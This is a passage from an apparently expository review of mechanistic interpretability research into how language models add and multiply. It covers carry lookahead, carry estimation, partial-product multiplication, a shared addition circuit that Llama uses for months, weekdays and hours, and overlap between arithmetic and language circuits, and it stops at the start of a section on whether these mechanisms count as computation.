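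There is some evidence that the choice of text can change the ranking in this way. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained small image classifiers with wrong labels on 10% of the images. In one of the last layers, keeping only the highest-ranking directions separated memorised labels from general ability more clearly when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images than when they included the wrong labels. The separation also varied by layer. In a related test, in which classifiers had to memorise labels for images of random noise, it was clear in the first layer and absent in the last.

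Testing the existing edited model would take fewer resources. Researchers could give it every two-digit sum and compare its errors with how often each sum appears in OLMo's public training text.

| | The model stored each sum | Sums share machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Which sums the edited model gets wrong | Mostly rare ones | Those that need a damaged step, such as a certain digit pair |
| Sums left out of the text for the new ranking | Most still fail | Most survive |

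If the left-out sums survived, that would not show that the model uses a general algorithm, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 also applies to thousands of problems and could move up the ranking too. Bernstein and colleagues found that low-ranking directions can also store rules. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and the networks eventually memorised the particular rules in their training data. When the researchers removed low-ranking directions from one MLP layer, the networks got worse at the memorised rules and better at new ones. Each memorised rule covered any number of inputs, so the networks had not stored individual answers, but they had not kept a method that worked for every rule either.

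## 2023 to 2026: carrying, longer numbers and multiplication

Most of the sums discussed so far would fit in a table of a million entries. Longer problems are harder to solve with a table or with rules that each cover a narrow range of numbers. Four-digit numbers alone form 81 million pairs. Longer problems are also harder to solve with a procedure, because a model that writes the leading digit first may need a carry that starts several columns away. For example, the answer to 4,996+3,007 starts with 8 rather than 7 only because the units digits, 6 and 7, add up to more than 9.

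### Looking one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models handle carrying by checking only the next column. The study covered Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, and Llama 3 8B, which writes up to three. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the first digit of a three-digit sum, probes read the last digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy in every layer, but read the middle digit much better.

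Under the proposed rule, the model adds the digits in the next column and computes the total for both the smallest and the largest carry that could arrive there. If both totals produce the same carry, the model uses it; otherwise, its choice between the two is a guess.

In 147+293, the tens column gives 4+9=13, so it carries a 1 whether or not it receives one from the units. The first digit is therefore 1+2+1=4, and the answer is 440. In 147+255, the tens column gives 4+5=9, so it carries a 1 only if it receives one. It does receive one, because 7+5=12, so the first digit is 4 and the answer is 402. A model that ignores the units can only guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

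The researchers tested the rule on five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Units carry, but tens do not | 236+125 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens carry | 252+163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, units carry | 246+155 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
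| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256+142 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma were less accurate exactly where the rule predicts. Llama was not, but it produces all three digits in one pass. On six-digit numbers, which it splits into two tokens, Llama showed the same weakness at the boundary between the tokens. It was usually correct when a carry started in the column just after the first token, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the carry started one column further right.

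However, the rule is too strict. A model that predicted the first digit without any information about the units would average 50% over the last two rows of the table, no matter how often it carried, because only one of the rows needs a carry. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must use some information about the units to predict the first digit.

The overall accuracy figures do not show this. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should give the correct first digit 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral. But they treat the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common. Of the 100 digit pairs, 10 add up to 9, so a model that guessed in those cases should score about 95%.

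Adding more numbers makes the problem worse because the carries get larger. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so every column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. Llama got 99.2% of sums right when adding two three-digit numbers, 59.5% with four and 0.9% with eleven. The researchers did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

### The carry as an estimate

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that allows for partial information about distant columns. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes single digits, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down:

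carry estimate = (sum of next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

For the first digit of 147+293, this gives 13/10 + 10/100 = 1.40, which rounds down to a carry of 1. For 147+255 it gives 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. The carry is again 1, but an error of just over 0.02 would bring the estimate below 1, and the model would write 3 instead of 4.

If the model's estimates are slightly noisy, it should make most of its mistakes when the exact value is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, with errors of one in a digit common near 1.0 and 2.0 and rare near 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit their results best. With that much noise, a model would drop the carry in 147+255 about a third of the time and almost never in 147+293. This prediction fits the results for Mistral and Gemma better than a coin toss does, although the noise estimate comes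 from another model and longer sums.

The researchers also found that Qwen's activations contained better information about the column sum than about the carry. Combining a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry gave the correct digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true column sum and a probe's reading of the carry. Qwen itself wrote 86.3% of the digits correctly.

They also pushed the model's final state from the average for one digit towards the average for the next, among cases with the same column sum. The output changed from 4 to 5, and states near the boundary needed a smaller push. This is weaker evidence than the pattern of errors, because the final state feeds directly into the logits. A push towards states that produce 5 should make 5 more likely whether or not the direction represents a carry.

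An estimated carry resembles the path in Claude that works out the rough size of a sum. It also fits a result from the later study in which Baeumel and colleagues swapped the activations of neuron groups linked to single digits. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347+231, which makes 578, but gave the units group its activations from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, the answer expected if the units group also supplied the carry. The rest of the model still had access to the original operands, so the test shows only that the tens digit doesn't get its carry from the units group. A carry estimated from the operands, separately from the units group, would produce the same result.

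### Adding three numbers at the last position

A language model could compute A+B+C using a subtotal, as is often done in school, by adding A and B at the position of B and passing the result on. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B needs such subtotals. The model correctly answered 99.4% of these sums with operands from 0 to 100.

They first prevented the positions from exchanging information about the particular sum in layers 0 to 14, by replacing the state at each position with its average over many sums that had the same token there. The state at B could still represent B but contained no information about A. Next, they let the last position receive information from the others only in layers 15 and 16. From layer 17 on, the rest of the calculation could use only the last position's own state.

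This reduced model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers, so Llama can add three numbers without forming a subtotal at an earlier position. It could still form one at the last position, where 15 layers remain. The full model also relies on attention from the last position to the operands. When the researchers blocked that attention in layer 15 alone, accuracy fell sharply on every task. Three attention heads in layers 15 and 16 each attended mainly to a different operand.

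In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run their own experiments on this circuit. Agents based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rediscovered how operands reach the last position, and the Claude agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. The replication may not be fully independent, because the agents could have known the published result.

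The shortcut works only for direct requests. The reduced model kept all of the correct answers for "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% for a word problem about cookies and 0.1% for a line of Python code. The full model needs the earlier exchanges between positions to identify which numbers to add.

### Multiplication and the matching of fragments

In 2023, multiplication seemed to show the limits of language models most clearly. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer.

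They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, the largest of them three digits by three. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had seen and failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps of long multiplication gave the same result. They also continued training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether the model would grok multiplication as small networks grok modular addition, but it did not.

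Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of calculations from their training data. The researchers broke long multiplication into a graph of single steps. For 7×49, for example, we multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6, then multiply 7 by 4 and add the 6 to get 34, which makes 343. For each intermediate result, they counted how often the chain of steps leading to it occurred in the training data. Chains from problems the model got right were much more common there than chains from problems it got wrong.

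This correlation doesn't show whether a model is matching familiar fragments or following a procedure, because people who use long multiplication also make fewer mistakes on the products they have practised most. If a model correctly combines familiar fragments in problems it has never seen, the frequency counts don't show how it combines them.

Some digits of a product also need very little calculation. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the operands, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, but the middle digits have no such shortcut. Dziri and colleagues found that models learned these shortcuts, which explains why wrong answers often started and ended correctly.

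The paper also contains a mathematical argument that undercuts the inference from failure to matching. If a procedure has n independent steps and each goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that every step is right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps will complete a 100-step calculation correctly about 37% of the time. So a model can follow the right procedure and still often fail on long problems.

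### How a small network learned to multiply

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of two networks of the same design, one that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers and one that had not. Each network had two layers of four attention heads each and was trained from scratch on 80,800 problems, about one in 1,000 of the possible pairs. Both read and wrote numbers with the units first, so they did not have to compute carries in advance.

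The middle digits are hard because they combine so many products. In 12×34, the units digit comes from 2×4=8. The tens column adds 1×4 and 2×3 to get 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column adds that 1 to 1×3, which gives 4, and the answer is 408. For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right needs four products of single digits, plus a carry that depends on six more. Bai and colleagues summarise everything needed for a digit in a running sum:

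running sum = products in this column + carry from the previous column

The digit is the remainder when the running sum is divided by 10, and the next carry is the running sum divided by 10, rounded down.

With ordinary training, on questions and answers alone, the network got about 1% of products right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. A network with 12 layers did no better. Changing an early digit of an operand had too little effect on the middle digits of the answer, which suggests the network had not learned to use all the products of digits it needed.

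The successful network trained on the same 80,800 problems, but at first they came with written steps. The researchers removed eight tokens of the steps after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. By then the network had learned to do the calculation internally, and it got all 1,000 test problems right.

At each position, an attention head in its first layer attends to one digit from each operand and stores information about the pair there. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs. The third digit from the right, for example, depends on the first number's hundreds digit times the second's units digit, the product of the two tens digits, and the first number's units digit times the second's hundreds digit. The network stores the last two of these pairs together, at the position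 of the second number's hundreds digit.

Bai and colleagues describe this as caching and retrieving partial products. But an attention head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, which identifies the digits but does not multiply them. A later step must turn 7 and 9, for example, into 63, and their analysis does not isolate that step. The network may have stored a 100-entry times table, or it may calculate the products from its representation of the digits.

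That representation uses waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2. In the last layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, and together they make the ten corners of a prism. Six wave terms, including a constant, explained 99% of the variation in a typical final state. The failing network had no obvious pattern of this kind.

To test their diagnosis, the researchers went back to training without written steps and added a second goal. Two heads in the second layer now had to predict the running sum for each digit:

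total loss = loss on the answer + λ × error in the predicted running sums

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. The network reached 99% accuracy. A two-layer transformer can therefore carry out the multiplication, but ordinary training did not lead it there. Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after further training.

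Other researchers have changed the format instead of the training goal. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line, which separates digits that have to be combined. On a two-dimensional grid of products, each step needs only nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), the answer had a space before each digit, and a small network used the positions of those spaces to represent the incoming carry. The paper suggests that large pre-trained models may lack a systematic way to carry because their training data never required them to learn one.

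### What written steps change

When a model answers immediately, it has to finish the calculation within a fixed number of layers. If it writes out steps first, it can use each written result when it produces later tokens. It can also work from right to left. For 147+255, it can start with 7+5=12, so it has each carry before it computes the next digit.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives an example in which a model has trained only on single-digit products, multiplications by 10 and additions. It has never seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit one, but it can still work out 4×23 in steps:

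1. 4×2 = 8
2. 8×10 = 80
3. 4×3 = 12
4. 80+12 = 92

The model could look up each line in a small table. The table need not contain 4×23, because the model gets the answer by choosing the right steps and using earlier results in later ones. By the working definitions, the whole sequence is a general procedure, even if every step is memorised. The model may also have memorised the pattern of steps, as pupils do, but that pattern applies to every problem of this type.

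A model's correct answer does not always come from the steps it writes. When Dziri and colleagues tested products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed steps with at least one mistake. They suggest that the model remembered these products from pre-training. It could also have computed some of them in its layers without relying on the written steps.

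Accuracy with written steps is therefore weak evidence of what the layers can do alone. To measure that directly, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, turned reasoning off and asked 13 models to multiply two four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in each prompt. The scores included 33.2% for GPT-5.2, 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 99.3% for the open model Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. Qwen scored 90.6% when they ran it themselves.

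These results make the 2023 claim that language models cannot multiply long numbers without help out of date. They are also hard to explain with a table of products, because a model would need about 80 million stored answers to get 99% of random four-digit problems right. That is implausible unless its developers had generated most of those answers on purpose. Nobody has traced the calculation inside these models, however, so it is not known whether they gather and combine partial products as the network in Bai and colleagues' study does.

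Written reasoning still helps with longer problems, as GPT-5's additions to 15 significant digits showed. But when a model calls a calculator or runs code, ordinary software does the arithmetic, so a correct answer shows only that the model chose the right operation and copied the numbers correctly.

### What failure on long problems shows

A model that fails on long numbers may still have a procedure that works on shorter ones. It may pass on too little information from distant columns, or make small errors that add up over many steps. Neither fault implies that the model has stored the answers.

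The kinds of sums the models get wrong are more informative than the drop in accuracy. A model that relied on a table should do worse on sums that were rare in its training data. It should do about equally well on 147+255 and 147+293, which have the same length and are probably about equally rare. Mistral and Gemma do worse on sums like 147+255 because of how the columns interact, as we would expect from a procedure that handles distant carries poorly.

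Success on numbers of the length used in training is also evidence of computation. The network trained with written steps that were later removed solved every new four-digit multiplication problem in the test, although its training had included only one in 1,000 of such problems. It was built and trained for four-digit numbers, and nothing suggests that it could multiply five-digit ones.

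## 2026: one addition mechanism reused for months, weekdays and hours

A model that has learned a general way to add could use it for questions that contain no written sum. There were signs of this in Claude, where the same feature helped with plain sums, tables and journal citations. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues traced a similar case through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, they found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

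### A circle of twelve months

Earlier work had suggested a different method. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order, and the weekdays in the same way. A model could therefore add months by rotating around the circle, as small networks do for modular addition. With 30 degrees for each month, August is at 240 degrees. Adding six months rotates it another 180 degrees to 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February.

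Engels and colleagues also tested whether the models use these circles. At the position of the month or weekday, they moved the model's state to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. They took this as evidence that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. But the test shows only that the model gets the starting month or weekday from the circle, which it could then convert to a number before adding.

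The mistakes of Llama 3.1 8B point towards conversion. Feucht and colleagues combined every month with every offset from 1 to 24 months. The model was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, and right 55.0% of the time when the sum was larger. On a circle, going from November to February should be no harder than going from May to August. But Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right when Engels and colleagues worded them differently, and more than half of those questions run past December.

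### Finding and swapping one quantity

To find out what happens inside the model, Feucht and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search. The model's state at each position is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The method looks for a subspace, a small set of directions in that vector, that carries one quantity, such as the starting month. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on two prompts, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April".
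2. They replace the part of the second state that lies in the subspace with the same part of the first.
3. If the subspace carries the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October.
4. They adjust the subspace, without changing the model, until as many swaps as possible give the intended answer.

In symbols, the swap is

new state = second state + R Rᵀ (first state − second state)

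where the columns of R are the directions of the subspace. The researchers fitted each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. Eight directions were enough for months and weekdays, while hours and plain sums needed up to 16.

They repeated the search after every attention and MLP layer, at the last position of the prompt. Layer 18 stood out, and the table shows how often swaps at that layer gave the intended answer.

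| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 points once the MLP in layer 18 had run, so this MLP seems to combine the month and the offset into an answer. In plain sums, the two operands were already hard to separate before this MLP, so earlier layers may have begun to combine them.

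Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a compatible boundary in Llama 3 8B by switching off attention in all layers from a chosen point onwards. Accuracy on three-digit sums fell close to zero when attention was off from layer 16, but stayed at 99.9% or more when it was off from layer 17 (counting layers from 0, as Feucht and colleagues do). By layer 17, the last position therefore has all the information needed for the sum, and the MLP layers can finish the calculation without attention. This fits an addition step at layer 18, but it would also fit one in a neighbouring layer.

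### From sums to months and back

Swaps between month questions can't show whether layer 18 represents the answer as February or as 14, because both lead to the same word. Feucht and colleagues therefore swapped answers between plain sums and calendar questions, using the subspaces for both tasks together. These swaps are stronger evidence than swaps within a task, because the researchers had not fitted the subspaces to make swaps between tasks work.

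The researchers first took the model's internal state from a sum such as 6+8 and put it into a question about months. If the model treats the sum, 14, as the number of a month, it should count on past December and answer February. With the swap at layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the swap worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own.

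In the other direction, they put the state from "six months after August" into a plain sum, which should make the model output 14, since August is month 8. The model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, and it never output the name of a month. When the answer to the month question was March, the model output 3 if the count stayed within the year and 15 if it passed December, so layer 18 had not yet reduced the sum to a position in the year.

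The researchers also ran this transfer on month questions that the model had answered wrongly. For example, twenty months after October is June, and the intermediate sum is 20+10=30. The model output the correct sum in 63% of these interventions, so in most cases it had added correctly and made its mistake when converting the sum to a month.

The weekday transfers are weaker evidence than those for months and hours, because Feucht and colleagues had to choose the numbering of the days to fit the results. When they moved weekday answers into plain sums, the outputs were consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. The same shift predicted transfers from sums to weekdays reasonably well. But in a later experiment, counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, gave the most consistent results. The researchers say they do not understand how Llama numbers the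 weekdays.

### 18+4 on several circles

To learn how layer 18 represents the sum, the researchers trained probes on plain sums to read the sum's position on circles with periods from 1 to 150. The clearest periods were 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the researchers also kept 50 and 100. The same probes found the same circles in calendar questions, although a model that rotated around the year would need a period of 12. A circle for the answer month appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

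To work out "four hours after 18:00", the model has to add 18 and 4. It adds their angles on each circle, as in the helix account.

| Period | Angle per step | 18 | 4 | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 36° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 18° | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |

The numbers that fit all four circles are 2, 22, 42 and so on. A circle of period 50 separates these three, because it puts 2 at 14.4 degrees, 22 at 158.4 and 42 at 302.4. It puts 72 in the same place as 22, but the sums in these hour questions never exceed 71.

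The circles also explain why some transferred answers were exactly 100 too high. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are small. A state transferred from a calendar question to a plain sum would then lack the information to distinguish 14 from 114.

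### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, the researchers looked for those in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely in the subspace for the answer. They measured

overlap = length of the part inside the subspace / length of the whole vector

and kept neurons with an overlap above 0.4, a threshold that they chose by eye. For plain sums this gave 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in that layer. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

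The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. The response of a neuron in the period-10 group repeats every ten numbers, and the neuron writes to the circle of period 10. One such neuron responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. With June counted as month 6, all three add a number ending in 7 to a number ending in 6.

A neuron always writes the same vector, so it contributes an arrow with a fixed direction on the plane of its circle. Its activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses it. A group's arrows add up to one arrow, whose angle gives the sum. For example, a simplified period-5 group might have two neurons, one with an arrow of length 0.59 at 90 degrees and the other with an arrow of length 0.81 at 180 degrees. Their combined arrow points to 144 degrees, the position of 22. The real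 group has six neurons, and its combined arrow roughly follows the correct angle as the starting hour changes.

This fills part of a gap in the helix account, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two operands into a sum. The Clock requires multiplication, which Llama's neurons can do because each multiplies two weighted sums of its input. For hour questions, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron, the first responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. For plain addition, however, both weighted sums depend on both operands in all 28 neurons. Feucht and colleagues show that the groups of neurons produce the right angles, but they do not derive a formula for each neuron's contribution, which Nanda and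 colleagues did for a small network.

### Removing the neurons

The researchers tested the 28 neurons by setting their activations to zero. In a second test, they kept these neurons and set all the others in layer 18's MLP to zero. Both tests left the rest of the model intact.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in that MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums, operands 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
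| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Removing 28 neurons from this MLP did far more damage than removing all its other neurons, so the drop depends on which neurons are removed. The model still got about a quarter of plain sums and half of the hour questions right without those 28, so other parts of the model must contribute to the addition or make up for the loss.

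When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the new errors in plain sums occurred when both operands were large. The researchers think their threshold left out some neurons with long periods, which would help determine the size of large sums. The 28 neurons also mattered for reworded questions, but less consistently. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39.5% in the intact model to 23.0% without the 28 neurons and 20.3% with only those neurons, so the rest of the MLP mattered at least as much for this question.

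Two of the 28 neurons deal with parity. One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other responds to two even numbers. Removing just these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, for example from February to January and March. Like the fast waves in GPT-2-XL, the parity neurons help to separate neighbouring numbers. Each looks, on its own, like one of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, such as "the result is even". The 2026 work adds that such neurons belong to groups that cover several periods and serve several tasks.

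### Setting the sum by hand

If later layers read the sum from the circles, changing the angles should change the answer. Feucht and colleagues tested this using probes trained only on plain sums. For "four months after March", they replaced the angles for 7 with those for 6, which should turn July into June. Averaged over all prompts, the model favoured the intended answer in all four tasks.

But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. At that strength, the intervention shows that the directions can control the answer, but not that they alone normally determine it. It was also unreliable for individual questions. It worked for most targets when the question asked for the month seven months after January, but largely failed when it asked for the month three months after. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the research,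 calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The experiment also sets the angle of the finished sum, so it does not test the addition itself. Engels and colleagues did change an operand in Mistral 7B by moving the starting weekday around its circle, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle. But they recorded only the model's answer, which does not show whether the model rotated around the week or converted the day to a number and added.

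### What the model may still look up

The transfers are hard to explain if Llama stores calendar questions with their answers. An entry pairing "six months after August" with "February" would not need to involve 14 or share neurons with 6+8. The neurons' responses also repeat at regular intervals over the whole range of sums, so a neuron that contributes to 6+8 also contributes to 16+8 and many other sums. This is evidence against another possibility, that Llama converts August to 8 and then looks up 6+8 in a table of sums.

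Stored pairs are more plausible at the start and end of the process, where August becomes 8 and 14 becomes February. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes the second conversion, but its accuracy on month questions fell from 100% for sums within the first year to 68.1% in the second and 30.8% in the third. The model also did poorly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24, even with sums in the same range as the calendar questions, so it does not seem to have a general ability to take remainders that it applies to calendars. It could have a small table that links 13 to January and 14 to February and becomes unreliable for larger numbers, or a calendar-specific conversion that loses precision.

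The detailed mechanism is also known in only one model and only for questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "What month is four months before July?"

### Reuse in other models and other wordings

Naganna and colleagues found broader but less detailed evidence of reuse in the three Llama models they studied. In each model, the layer from which a probe could usually read the answer was the same for symbols, code and word problems. That was layer 19 in the largest model, 18 in the next and 14 in the smallest. Each model therefore seems to reach the answer at the same stage however the problem is written.

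Reuse is far from automatic, however. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models from six families the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the answer and calculated

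overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

between digits and each language. The average was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means that the two sets have about a quarter of their neurons in common. That is much more than chance would produce, but most of the neurons differ.

Models with more overlap were also better at sums written in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. Within a model, answers to sums in words were almost always wrong when the sums barely engaged the neurons for digits. Strong engagement made a correct answer more likely but not certain. de Varda and colleagues point out that they measured which neurons take part, not what those neurons compute. Their results are consistent with models having one good mechanism for adding but often failing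 to use it for sums in words.

### Are arithmetic and language separate?

If months and hours can use the same addition mechanism as plain sums, other language tasks might share parts of it too. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano tested this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026), using ten tasks and five models, including Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they kept the 2.5% of connections between components that mattered most, which made up the task's circuit. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on every task by replacing the values on all other connections with those from a second prompt that had a different answer. A score of 1 means the preference for the right answer is as strong as in the intact model, and 0 means it is no stronger than on the second prompt. Scores can fall outside this range.

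The table shows some of Llama's scores. Calculations were short expressions such as 2\*1+3. Verb agreement means choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet", and naming a category means completing "roses, and other" with "flowers".

| Circuit found for | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
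| Calculation in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Naming a category | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The two arithmetic circuits were almost interchangeable. The circuit for digits scored 0.48 on calculations written in words, close to the 0.51 scored by the circuit for words. This is compatible with the small overlap that de Varda and colleagues found, because a few shared components can account for much of a circuit's performance. It is also evidence against the model recalling stored strings of text, since a memorised "2\*1+3=5" would not help with "two times one plus three".

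Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language circuits are largely separate. The arithmetic circuits were nearly useless for pronouns and categories, but in Llama the separation was less clean in the other direction. Llama's circuit for naming categories scored 0.34 on calculations in digits, more than half the arithmetic circuit's score. In Gemma 2 2B, the category circuit scored only 0.09 and the arithmetic circuit 0.41. Llama's arithmetic may therefore depend on some connections that language tasks also need, such as those that carry information to the last position. Kisako and colleagues warn that circuits with little overlap may not work independently. They used one method to find the circuits, and it considered only the first token of each answer.

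There is also no single language circuit from which arithmetic could be separate. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that circuits for different grammatical and lexical tasks did not overlap especially strongly, although they were more alike in the tasks they could perform. A separate arithmetic circuit would also be little evidence of whether a model calculates, because a table of sums could have its own circuit.

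Kisako and colleagues compared the circuit models use to find which part of 6+2\*5 has to be calculated first with the one they use to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Neither circuit could do the other task well. More surprisingly, the circuit for finding the first step scored only 0.29 when Llama had to do the calculation, half the arithmetic circuit's score. The researchers suggest that models may calculate several terms at once instead of following the order people learn at school.

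## Do these mechanisms count as computation?

A language model runs on chips that multiply and add numbers, so in one sense everything it does is computation, even if it answers 36+59 by looking up a stored "95". The harder question is whether, at the higher level of operands, digits and carries, the model calculates the sum or retrieves a stored answer.

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what makes a physical system compute. They mostly had brains and digital computers in mind, but their accounts also suggest criteria for judging the mechanisms in language models.

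### An algorithm in the causal structure

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose that a system implements an algorithm when its causes and effects mirror the algorithm's steps. They describe the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from others, and look for a translation from the system's states to the values of those variables. The translation has to hold when someone interferes with the system, too:

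translation of (the system's run after a change) = the algorithm's run after the matching change

For Llama's calendar questions, the variables could be the number of the starting month, the offset and their sum. Setting the sum to 14 in the algorithm makes the answer February. If the matching change inside the model also makes it answer February, and the results also match for the other values and variables, the model implements the algorithm. Feucht, Geiger and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they moved sums between plain additions and calendar questions.

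On this account, a lookup table also implements an algorithm, but one that goes from the operands to the answer in a single step, with no intermediate variable for a researcher to change. So the useful question is which algorithm a model implements and what its intermediate variables are.

Geiger and colleagues also give three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about a quantity, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. The sum in Llama's layer 18 seems to meet all three. Probes can read it, swapping it changes the answer, and a wrong value tends to produce a wrong month, at least when researchers amplify that value.

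Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Strictly speaking, a network that gets 97% of additions right implements a slightly different algorithm, one that includes the mistakes. Geiger and colleagues allow for approximate matches and suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the mistakes, can still be the better explanation, for example because it predicts more. This is another reply to Nikankin and colleagues, who treat Llama 3 8B's mistakes as evidence against the model using an algorithm.

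### Computation as the job of a mechanism

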